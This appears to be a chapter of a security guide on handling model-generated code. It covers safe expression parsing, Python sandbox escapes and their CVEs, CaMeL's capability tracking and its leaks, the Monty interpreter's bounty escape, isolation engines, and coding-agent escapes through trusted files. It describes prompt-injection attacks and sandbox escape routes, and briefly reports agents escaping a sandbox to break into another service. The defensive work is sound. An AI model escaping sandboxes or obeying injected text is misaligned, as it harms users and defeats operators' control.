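Arithmetic is harder to handle with a schema, because an expression can have any number of parts and brackets. The following Python function accepts numbers, brackets and the four basic operators. Unlike numexpr's evaluate function and SymPy's sympify, it never calls eval.

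```python
import ast
import operator

OPERATORS = {
    ast.Add: operator.add,
    ast.Sub: operator.sub,
    ast.Mult: operator.mul,
    ast.Div: operator.truediv,
}

def calculate(text):
    if len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("too long")
    return compute(ast.parse(text, mode="eval").body)

def compute(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
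        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
        left = compute(node.left)
        right = compute(node.right)
        return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](left, right)
    raise ValueError("not permitted")
```

Given the text "2*(3+4)", ast.parse returns this tree:

```
multiply
├── 2
└── add
    ├── 3
    └── 4
```

The brackets are gone because they served only to put the addition below the multiplication. The compute function starts at the top and finds a multiplication, which is in its table of operators. It computes the left side, 2, and then the right side, where it adds 3 and 4 to get 7. It then multiplies 2 by 7 and returns 14.

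Given `print(1)`, `ast.parse` returns a call at the top of the tree. A call is neither a number nor one of the four operations, so `compute` reaches its last line and raises an error. The same happens with an attribute, which is a name after a dot, as in `(5).real`. Rejecting attributes matters because in ordinary Python an attacker can use a chain of them to get from a number to functions that open files.

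The function compute accepts only what its code explicitly permits. If a later version of Python adds a new kind of expression, compute will reject it without any change to the code. A blocklist of dangerous expressions would let it through until someone updated the list.

The check on the number's type is also needed because Python stores text as a constant, and multiplying text by a number repeats it that many times. Without the check, a user could request a billion copies of a letter and fill the server's memory.

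The function rejects "-5+3", which makes it slightly too strict for everyday use. Python reads that minus sign as an operation on a single number, so the developer has to add a rule for it. The application also has to catch errors such as division by zero.

### Short inputs that demand a lot of work

Parsing prevents the text from running code, but an attacker may still be able to overload the program. If the calculator accepts only whole numbers and addition, subtraction and multiplication, the result can't be much longer than the input, because the product of two numbers has no more digits than the two numbers together. A 200-character input therefore can't produce a huge result.

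Allowing exponentiation changes this. The Python expression `9**9**9` is seven characters long, and its result has about 370 million digits. No computer could store the result of `9**9**9**9`.

Limiting the exponent to 100 is not enough, because an attacker can apply one power after another. Ten to the power of 100 has 101 digits. Raising that to the power of 100 gives 10,001 digits, and doing so again gives just over a million. The developer also has to limit the size of the base, or convert every number to floating point, a format with a fixed size. A floating-point power that exceeds about 10^308 causes an error almost at once, but the format keeps only about 16 significant digits.

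ast.literal_eval has a similar weakness. Python's documentation used to describe the function as safe, but now calls that description misleading. It warns that a fairly small input can exhaust the memory or the stack, the space a program uses to keep track of nested work, and crash the process. For this reason it advises against using the function on untrusted data. The documentation is milder about JSON, and recommends limiting the size of the input.

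vLLM's developers marked their new call to literal_eval with the comment "safer", which is about right. The repaired function catches three types of error. When vLLM processes a complete reply, code further out catches other errors and returns the reply as ordinary text. But no code inside the process can recover from a crash of the process itself, and a crash would cut off every application that was using the server.

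Even searching the reply for a tool call can create a vulnerability. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) describes another vLLM parser, which looked for tool calls with a complicated regular expression, a pattern for matching text. With some regular expressions, the number of ways to attempt a match grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each extra character doubles the work, 30 extra characters multiply it by about a billion. An attacker could use this to severely slow the service or make it unavailable.

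Despite these flaws, replacing eval with a parser is a large improvement. An operator can restart a crashed server, but if an attacker has read the server's keys, the operator has to replace them all and find out what the attacker did with them. Limits on input length, running time and memory prevent most overloads, and the parser can run in a separate process so that a crash doesn't stop anything else.

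### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing a badly formed reply, whereas validation rejects the reply after it is written. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. With constrained decoding, the software that runs the model removes every token that would break the required format and picks from the rest. If the schema calls for a whole number, for example, the software excludes letters even when the model assigns them a high probability.

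According to an automated answer on vLLM's forum, *How does `tool_choice` effect vllm?*, vLLM limits the model's reply to valid calls that match the tools' schemas when the application requires a tool call. Other settings may leave the output unrestricted, so a developer should check which setting is in use.

Having the model service enforce an output format makes an application more reliable, because fewer replies fail validation. It also offers some protection, since an attacker can't put a function call in a field that holds only whole numbers. The application still needs to validate each reply, because a reply may stop at its length limit and leave incomplete JSON, and the developer may later switch to a service that doesn't enforce the format.

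Constrained decoding also doesn't affect why a model chooses a value. If an injected instruction causes a model to request a refund, the software only ensures that the request is well formed.

### Valid values that do harm

Parsing turns the model's reply into separate values, but whoever influenced the reply may still have chosen those values. A schema that defines a file path as text will accept `../payroll.csv`, so the file tool has to check where the path leads. Similarly, a field for a web address will accept an attacker's address, and a field for a shell command will accept one that deletes a folder.

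Parsed values remain untrusted wherever the application sends them next. A customer's name can pass through a JSON parser safely and still cause harm if the program later inserts it into a shell command. Python can avoid the shell by starting a program directly with a list of arguments, which keeps each value separate from the command, much as a placeholder does in a query. Even then, many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so a file name chosen by an attacker can change what the program does.

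Allowing fewer values in a field limits the harm an attacker can do. If an assistant only needs three reports, the model can return one of three names and the host application can look up the path itself, so an attacker can't choose the path. This is often simpler than checking a path, but it doesn't work for an assistant that has to search thousands of documents or write new code for each question.

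Some harmful requests contain no suspicious values. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has a tool that cancels an order given its eight-digit number, and a visitor asks it to cancel someone else's order. The number is valid, the order exists and the model has called the right tool. To prevent the cancellation, the host application has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. It has to take that customer's identity from the login session, because the visitor could influence a customer number in the tool call.

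## Restricting what the interpreter accepts

Some applications need the model to write whole programs because no fixed list of operations covers what users ask for. For example, an assistant that compares sales across regions may need loops, variables and a sequence of steps its developer didn't foresee. The developer can still limit the language the model writes in.

A developer can start with all of Python and take away the dangerous parts by removing built-in functions, rejecting code that contains certain words or imports, or checking the syntax tree before running the code. The alternative is to build a small interpreter that supports only listed operations, as the arithmetic function in the previous section does. If an attacker tries something the developer did not foresee, the small interpreter returns an error because it has no code for it, while full Python runs it unless one of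 the developer's restrictions happens to block it.

### Taking parts away from Python

Every value in Python is an object with references to other objects. A number refers to its class, the definition that all numbers of its kind share. Classes refer to other classes, and a function written in Python refers to the contents of its module, the file of code it came from. Code can follow these references from a harmless value to a module that opens files or starts programs, often without naming that module.

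Removing the name `open` doesn't remove the function, which stays in the process's memory. A filter that looks for the word "open" fails for the same reason, and an attacker can also assemble a forbidden word from pieces while the code is running. A syntax tree check is harder to fool than a text search, but it happens before the code runs, so the tree may show that an expression looks something up without showing what it will find.

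Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, spent three years on pysandbox, a project for running untrusted code inside an ordinary Python process. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) explained to other Python developers why he now considered the design unsafe.

Stinner released version 1.0 of his Python sandbox in June 2010. Three months later, someone found that code inside the sandbox could escape by changing the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways of changing a table, but someone soon found another. In 2013, a security challenge revealed two more vulnerabilities in less than a day. One used an unrelated function to read files, although Stinner had blocked the function that opens them. Python displays the faulty line when it reports a syntax error, so an attacker could make it treat any file as code and read the contents from the error messages.

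Stinner concluded that a sandbox like pysandbox is only as secure as all of Python, because a single bug anywhere can allow an escape. Two directories of Python 3.4 alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C. Each fix also made the sandbox less useful. By the end, a program could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and Stinner thought pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than "1+(2*3)". He recommended running the entire Python process inside an external sandbox.

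In the same discussion, Coghlan (2013) wrote that he trusted only the underlying platform's mechanisms, and that even Lua, a language with far less to attack, is hard to secure inside a process. Python's creator, van Rossum (2013), praised Stinner for publishing a negative result.

Three years later another developer invited people to break a restricted version of Python. It replaced getattr, the function that looks up an object's attributes, and inspected the syntax tree. In *Challenge*, Stinner (2016) got past both measures because a helper function still used the original getattr. The restricted code could obtain a protected value through the helper without doing the forbidden lookup itself.

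### The same mistake in AI frameworks

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents, had a function, safe_eval, meant to limit what generated code could do. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail*, insufficient validation in the function let an attacker bypass these limits through prompt injection. In a demonstration, the code created a file on the system. The attack bypassed the developers' fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-39662. OSV's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024) lists a severity of 9.8.

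PandasAI has a model write Python or SQL to answer questions about a user's data. It limited imports, used allowlists and had protections against manipulative prompts, but NVIDIA's researchers got past all three, according to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2024-12366, affects version 2.4.3 and earlier. The developers responded by adding a security setting with three levels, one of which turns the protection off, and releasing a separate sandbox.

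An allowlist is usually safer than a blocklist, but in full Python, allowing a module can also allow whatever the code can reach through it. This happened in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for agents that act by writing Python. Its local executor checked code before and during the run. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* reports an escape from the executor in version 1.14.0, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-5120* explains that attackers could use the permitted modules and functions to run any code on the host. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0. CERT.hr rates its severity at 7.6, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) gives 9.9.

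JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) describes a second escape, CVE-2025-9959, which followed within months and affects versions before 1.21.0. The executor did not fully check attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores. Python uses these for many of the links between objects, including the link from a value to its class. To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needs a prompt injection that makes the agent write the malicious code.

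Text filters on shell commands also proved inadequate in 10 of the 11 open-source AI agents surveyed by the security company Adversa AI, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Checking the syntax tree can work if the list of permitted elements is very short, as in Semantic Kernel's repaired hotel filter, because a reviewer can check what each item makes reachable. When the list includes whole modules, as in smolagents, the reviewer would have to follow every reference out of every module.

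### How CaMeL tracks each value

Generated code that is kept away from files and passwords can still send the intended document to the wrong person. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem with CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), a system that combines a restricted language with rules about where data may go. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design, which builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal.

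Willison's proposal uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives outside text. The quarantined model processes outside text and has no tools. It stores its answers under labels, so the privileged model can have the host application display "summary 1" without receiving the summary itself.

An attacker can still change the data used in an action under this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both the document's title and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model, which never receives the address, then sends the document to the attacker.

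In CaMeL, the privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

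A custom interpreter then works through the program's syntax tree. It gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. An outsider could have influenced the notes, so the interpreter tags them as untrusted. It gives the address and the title the same tag, because both come from the notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool's policy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a computer, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the tags. A policy for send_email might allow a confidential document to be sent only to people entitled to read it. If Bob's real address is on the approved list, the email is sent. If the notes supplied an unknown address, the host application can refuse to send the email or ask the user.

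A hidden instruction can change a value in this program, but it can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before the notes were read. It can still do some harm within the existing steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a calendar injection that changes the text of an email the user asked for.

The design also rules out some useful requests. If a user asks an assistant to open a file and carry out the instructions in it, the privileged model can't write the steps without seeing the file. Even for routine tasks, it needs the format of each tool's results in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the first result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks left out this format, so the researchers had to add it.

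CaMeL protects users against the documents their assistants read, and assumes the user's own request is honest. On a public website, the user may be the attacker. The privileged model will then write whatever program the attacker asks for, and only the limits of the language and the policies on the tools restrict what that program can do.

### What the checks cost

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while some of the material it reads contains injections. Tallam and Miller (2025) state in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks, but their reference for this figure points to a different paper.

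Three later tests of CaMeL with its policies on found much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) used the full benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tasks but also ran CaMeL with its policies off.

| Test of CaMeL | Policies | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | on | 0 of 629 | 31.0% |
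| *Kairos*, full benchmark | on | 0.4% | 37.0% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | on | 0 of 231 | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | off | 1 of 240 | 71.1% |

All three groups were presenting their own defences, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in CaMeL. The comparison by Garby and colleagues is the most useful, because it separates the effect of the policies from that of the restricted language. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the banking tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The policies seem to account for much of the lost usefulness, and a more permissive policy might recover some of it. But the banking set has only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way.

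Garby and colleagues also examined how much protection comes from writing the program first. In 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would not include, so it should fail even without policies. In the other 47, the user's task already required the tools the attacker needed, so protection depended on policies.

With the policies off, two attacks from the first group still succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, with a branch for every available tool. The loop was in effect an evaluator for the attacker's text, written in the restricted language. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

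The design also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, with GPT-4o. Someone has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a substantial job for a company with hundreds of tools. Users also have to approve the cases that the policies leave open, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests will start approving them without reading them.

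### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's protection against misdirected data depends on its tags following every value, and Garby and colleagues found places where the tags did not. In one case, when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the result was tagged as trusted.

CaMeL's interpreter can also leak secret data through lines that don't run. It marks a variable as secret when a line that depends on secret data changes it. Suppose a program starts with a note that reads "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is low, the interpreter marks the note as secret. If the balance is high, the line that changes the note doesn't run, so the note stays public and a later line may email it, revealing to the recipient that the balance is high. An attacker who controls only the documents can't write such a program, so this gap matters mainly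 when the user is hostile or the privileged model writes one by accident.

CaMeL also tries again when a program fails, using ordinary Python code that runs outside the tracking interpreter. Each attempt can reveal whether a policy blocked the program, and with enough of these yes-or-no answers an attacker could recover a whole secret. CaMeL hides parts of its error messages to reduce the risk, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough. Tallam and Miller point out a related leak, in which a program fetches a web page a secret number of times and anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number.

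*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical analysis of several defences, likewise concludes that tags are insufficient for some programs if they track data but not which branch the program takes.

Garby and colleagues designed a small language, LLMbda, to avoid these problems, and verified its tracking rules with a proof checker. Their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had accepted the untrusted payment details in advance, using a feature called endorsement. Removing the endorsement blocks the attack but also prevents the legitimate payment.

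### Interpreters built for generated code

CaMeL's interpreter is part of a research system. Developers who want only a restricted language can use Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python. The company Pydantic wrote it in Rust to run code generated by models. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 in November, and a package index lists it as ready for production.

Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that the Monty interpreter contains no code for opening files, reading environment variables, connecting to the network or starting programs. When generated code tries to open a file, the interpreter pauses and passes the request to the host application, which determines the response. Monty offers eval and exec, but they run the text they are given inside Monty under the same limits, so they give an attacker no additional capabilities.

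A developer can give generated code extra functions, such as one that looks up a price. These functions run in the host application with all of its permissions. If one of them takes a path and returns the file's contents, generated code running in Monty can read any file the host application can.

Pydantic invited the public to break Monty and offered a reward for reading a secret stored in an environment variable. Someone read the secret in less than 48 hours. Pydantic reported almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and paid $5,000 to Owen Kwan of Veria Labs, the first to report the escape.

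The flaw was in how the interpreter managed memory. Rust normally prevents a program from using memory it has already released, but developers can switch off this protection in sections marked "unsafe". Monty had a few such sections, which relied on another part of the program never to release an object still in use. That part could lose track of a list during sorting and release it too early. An attacker could then put different data in its place and take control of the interpreter.

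The escape therefore relied on sorting a list, a harmless operation that almost any allowlist would include. Pydantic fixed the flaw and reviewed the remaining unsafe sections.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round, which began at the end of May 2026, and announces a third for August. By then Pydantic had also moved Monty into a separate process that can crash without stopping the host application. That process starts with almost no environment variables, so it doesn't hold the application's keys.

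Some of Monty's default settings suit trusted users better than strangers. Monty reuses each process for up to 1,000 sessions, so an attacker who compromises a process could see later users' data until Monty replaces that process. Pydantic recommends a limit of one session per process when users don't trust each other. A local installation also has no overall deadline for a request unless the developer sets one.

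Speed is Monty's main attraction. According to Pydantic's *Monty*, creating a sandbox and running ten commands takes 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 900 milliseconds for a container on the same machine. The comparison favours Monty because it uses processes that are already running, while the container starts from scratch and reruns the earlier commands each time.

### When the interpreter is enough

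A filter on top of full Python should not be the only protection for a server that runs strangers' code. It can still be useful as an extra layer because it stops clumsy attacks and some of the model's own mistakes. A log of rejected code may also give the operator early warning.

A very small interpreter can serve as the security boundary. If the furniture shop's delivery calculator uses the arithmetic function from the previous section, a reviewer can read every line of the code that handles its sums. With limits on input size and running time, the shop has little reason to run the calculator in a container. A search filter that only compares a record's fields can be equally simple.

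Once the language has lists, functions and its own memory management, the interpreter is larger and harder to check. Monty's first public test shows that an attacker may need only one bug in it. Prefect, whose software runs generated code in Monty, helped pay for the second round's reward. In Pydantic's announcement, Prefect warned that an escape from an interpreter embedded in an application "is a host compromise".

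How far to rely on the interpreter for general-purpose code depends on what an attacker could reach after escaping it. If the interpreter runs in the same process as customer records or payment keys, it should be an extra layer inside limits that the operating system enforces. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, tried a similar arrangement, running Monty inside WebAssembly, a separate restricted environment, so that an attacker would have to escape both. If the process holds no secrets and handles only one user's data, an attacker gains much less by escaping, and some operators may reasonably accept the interpreter as the main barrier.

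## Isolating code that has to run

Data-analysis assistants often have to run code that nobody has read, as do coding agents that test their own changes. NVIDIA advises developers to match a model's output to a fixed set of permitted functions where they can, and to use an isolated sandbox where they have to run generated code. NVIDIA argues that filtering the code first is not enough, so developers have to limit what the code can reach while it runs.

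The limits on isolated code depend largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send the kernel a request called a system call. Most isolation methods restrict the system calls the code can make or give it a different kernel.

### Six kinds of boundary

The simplest boundary is a separate process under an account with few permissions. The generated code then does not share the host application's memory, and the kernel applies the account's file permissions to it. But the code still shares the kernel, file system and network with the rest of the machine, and on a typical Linux server any account can read many of the files. A new process also inherits its parent's environment variables unless the developer clears them, so the code can read any of the application's keys stored there.

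Seccomp, a feature of the Linux kernel, restricts the process further. The developer attaches a filter, and the kernel checks every system call against it. A filter can block all network connections, for example, but it can't allow one file and block another, because it receives a path only as a memory address. Landlock, a separate Linux feature, can restrict access by path. The host's kernel still handles the calls that pass the filter.

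A container gives the code its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network. The host's kernel creates and enforces these views, so the code still shares a kernel with the host. Docker containers add a seccomp filter, but by default the filter blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov's *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that one kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape, and recommends stronger isolation for generated code.

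Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the code's system calls itself, and a filter limits it to 84 kinds of call to the real kernel. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. The model's replies took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the slowdown.

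A microVM, or small virtual machine, gives the code its own Linux kernel. Amazon runs its Lambda and Fargate services on one such system, Firecracker (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*). The processor's virtualisation features keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's. The code still shares the host's hardware and uses a small host program that imitates devices such as a disk. Firecracker's filter limits that program to 55 different system calls.

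WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions provided by the runtime, the software that runs it. The runtime enforces this boundary, whereas a container relies on the operating system to enforce its boundary, as *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains. The runtime is a process on the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose whatever that process can reach.

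The table gives approximate start-up times. Most come from *Sandlock* (2026), in which Wang and Zheng present their own process sandbox. The WebAssembly figures and the lower Firecracker figure come from *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) and were measured on a different machine. The first row is Sandlock's total start-up time minus the delay it adds.

| Method | Start-up | Common compatibility problem |
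|---|---|---|
| Separate process | 1 ms | few |
| Process with seccomp and Landlock (Sandlock) | 6 ms | a library needs a blocked call |
| Container (Docker) | 300 ms | software missing from the image |
| gVisor | 200 ms | a call that gVisor doesn't fully imitate |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 100 ms, or 30 ms if prepared in advance | needs hardware virtualisation, which some rented servers lack |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | 6 ms for an empty function, about 150–160 ms for two larger ones | Python and its compiled libraries need special builds |

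Docker is the slowest here, and preparing its image and network adds more of the delay than isolating the code does. Bubblewrap, which creates similar private views without Docker's images, starts in about 30 milliseconds.

### Are sandboxes too heavy?

Liu, Deng and colleagues suggested in their 2024 LLMSmith study that conventional sandboxes might be impractical for frameworks built on language models. They considered sandboxes too large for lightweight applications and thought strict limits could break a framework's features.

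Starting the sandbox is no longer a serious obstacle, since even 300 milliseconds is short compared with most model replies. Loading the libraries takes longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed three common Python libraries in a fresh sandbox and found that each took between 1 and 2.8 seconds to load from precompiled files. Isolation therefore adds a delay that a host application would avoid by running the code in its own process with the libraries already loaded.

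Readie reduces that delay with snapshots, copies of a sandbox's memory saved just after the libraries load. In the same test, a sandbox restored from a snapshot was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The full system runs on gVisor and keeps 33 snapshots with different sets of libraries, choosing the best one for each script. It took 0.77 seconds on average to prepare for a test script, and 1.86 seconds for scripts generated without reference to the ones it had planned for.

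Readie's snapshots and packages take up 15 GB, which is a lot for a small application, but a service that only draws charts needs just one snapshot.

The loss of features is harder to avoid. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the code imported packages it had not used before at some point after the first step. A sandbox without network access can't download a missing package, so the developer has to install likely packages in advance and accept that some tasks will fail.

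### Differences between products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the vulnerabilities published between May 2024 and May 2026 in several isolation engines. The four in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, all allowed some form of escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker had two, and both could affect the host. One let an attacker overwrite host files through a symbolic link, and the other could corrupt the memory of Firecracker's process, though nobody had published a complete takeover of the host.

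These counts are too small to rank the engines, and a high count may only mean that more people looked for vulnerabilities. libkrun, another microVM engine, had no published vulnerabilities, but the researchers also found no public programme of automated testing for it. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities over the same period. Code in an ordinary container can exploit any of these that it can trigger with its permitted system calls.

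A product can also weaken the engine it uses. Daytona, a container product, started its containers in a "privileged" mode that turned off Docker's filter. In 28 checks for information that identifies the host, Daytona revealed ten items, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. gVisor revealed two, and E2B, which uses Firecracker, revealed none. But the self-hosted version of E2B used a Firecracker release that E2B's developers had not updated for 399 days, so it could lack security fixes already available for Firecracker.

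The study assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own machine. It doesn't cover attacks by one customer on another, or side channels, in which code infers secrets from effects such as the timing of shared hardware.

### Network access and secrets

Code that cannot escape a sandbox can still send out the data inside it, so a sandbox should have no network access by default. If the code needs a particular service, a proxy outside the sandbox can allow that service and block the rest.

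A list of permitted addresses can be too broad. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a legitimate one, so their tool can also check the site name, the path and the type of request. For encrypted traffic, these checks work only if the software in the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate. Data can also leak through a permitted site, as it did through Hugging Face's download counts in the Claude Code flaw. Network controls can also have flaws. Prasakis cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get from their sandbox to the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face.

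Liu and colleagues warned in the AgentFuzz study that a container holding the whole agent doesn't protect the keys and data inside it. A developer can instead put only the generated code and the data it needs in the sandbox, and keep the host application, the model key and the database password outside.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* treats storing secrets in environment variables as acceptable when a container runs only the developer's own code. But an agent that can run commands can print those secrets. In NVIDIA's tests, blocking network access did not always protect them, because the researchers could get the agent to reveal them in its chat replies.

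When generated code has to use a protected service, a broker outside the sandbox can make the request on its behalf or issue a token that expires quickly. The code can still misuse this access while it lasts, but it never receives the permanent key. A broker can't protect the data the code has to analyse, so the developer should supply only the rows and columns needed for the task.

### Time, memory and disposal

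Generated code can also do harm by running forever, filling memory or starting thousands of copies of itself. Control groups, another feature of the Linux kernel, can limit memory, processor use and the number of processes. Sandlock does not use control groups and tracks memory by intercepting system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for accidental overuse, but say control groups are stronger against deliberate attacks.

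The time limit should count elapsed time as well as processor time, because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory.

The operator should destroy the sandbox after the job. If another user gets the same sandbox, their code can read files the previous user left behind or load a modified library that an attacker left there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, with a pool started in advance to reduce the wait. Because the sandbox lasts for the whole session, an analyst can keep variables between questions without sharing them with other users.

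Some tasks require undoing a single step. DeltaBox, a research system described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), saves only the changes between steps and can restore an earlier state in under ten milliseconds.

### A chart service

Suppose a shop lets its managers ask for charts of its sales. The host application first queries the database using an account that can read only what the manager is allowed to see, and saves the result as a file. It then asks the model for Python code to draw the chart and starts a container to run that code:

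```
docker run --rm -i --name chart-8841 \
  --runtime=runsc --network=none --read-only \
  --memory=512m --memory-swap=512m \
  --cpus=1 --pids-limit=64 \
  --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --user=65534:65534 --tmpfs=/tmp:size=64m \
  --mount=type=bind,src=/jobs/8841/sales.csv,dst=/data/sales.csv,readonly \
  chart-image
```

The runsc option selects gVisor. The container has no network access. The code can read the sales file but can't change it, and it can write only to a small temporary folder that disappears with the container. Setting both memory options to 512 MB prevents the code from using the disk as extra memory. The command passes no secrets, and the developer also has to keep them out of the image.

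Docker has no time limit option, so the host application starts a timer and kills the named container after 30 seconds. Stopping only the docker command could leave the container running.

The host application sends the code through the container's standard input and reads the chart image from its standard output. A shared output folder would be riskier because the code could save a symbolic link under the chart's filename. A host application that didn't check for links would follow it and return one of its own files.

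The host application treats the returned bytes as untrusted:

1. It stops reading after 2 MB and kills the container if more arrives.
2. It confirms that the data begins as a PNG file, a common image format. It doesn't accept SVG images, which can contain scripts.
3. It reads the width and height before unpacking the image, and rejects anything larger than 2,000 by 1,500 pixels. A small file can describe an image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, which would need 10 GB of memory at four bytes per pixel.
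4. It unpacks the image and saves a fresh copy in a second restricted process, since image software can have flaws too. This also removes hidden text fields and any data added after the image.

If a step fails, the service sends the manager a fixed error message instead of Python's own error text, which could contain anything the code put in it. The drawback is that the model can't use Python's text to correct a simple mistake.

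With this design, the attack on Vanna.AI could no longer list the server's files or read its keys. The attacker's code would still run, but it could reach only the sales file and the software in the image.

The chart can still be wrong even if the image passes every check. A customer could enter an instruction as a delivery note, and if the model reads that note while writing the code, it may leave out certain sales or add a false message with the attacker's web address.

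The image can also carry hidden data. A 2 MB picture can hide nearly 2 MB in its pixels, enough for about 40,000 customer records of 50 bytes each, and saving a fresh PNG copy doesn't remove the data because it preserves the pixels. This does little harm if the manager was entitled to the whole file, but the image can expose data if the file included other managers' information or if the manager publishes the chart.

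A user can also start too many jobs at once. A hundred could occupy about 50 GB of memory even if each stays within its limit, so the service also needs limits per user and across all users. There is still a small risk that the code escapes through a flaw in gVisor or the kernel, so it is important to update both promptly.

### Coding agents

A coding agent needs broader access than the chart service because it edits projects, installs packages and runs tests. Prasakis reports that the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build use operating-system or language features instead of a separate kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's sandbox-runtime confines an agent on the user's machine with operating-system controls and sends the agent's network traffic through a proxy that filters by domain.

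Many developers don't use a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those 68 ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community and university forums, so the figure is only a rough indication of how common sandboxing is.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) treats three controls as mandatory: blocking network connections except to known destinations, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking writes to configuration files even inside it. The operating system should enforce these controls, because an agent's own software can check a command before it starts but can't control what it does once it is running.

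NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel, restrictions on reading files outside the project, and a fresh approval each time an action would break the rules. Many agents sandbox only their command-line tools, so NVIDIA advises sandboxing the whole editor and any helper programs it starts. In later guidance, NVIDIA also recommends that agents install packages only from approved sources, since installing a package can run code.

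NVIDIA makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it suggests, so it has an interest in this advice. But it also recommends competing tools, and most of the controls it describes don't depend on a particular product.

### Files that other programs trust

In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven ways around the restrictions of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case the agent didn't have to break the sandbox directly.

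Software projects contain many files that can have this effect. An editor may run a command named in the project settings, or look in the project folder for a copy of Python and start it. These features were convenient and fairly safe when developers wrote the files themselves. But an agent that has read a malicious web page can write the same files, and the editor would handle them the same way.

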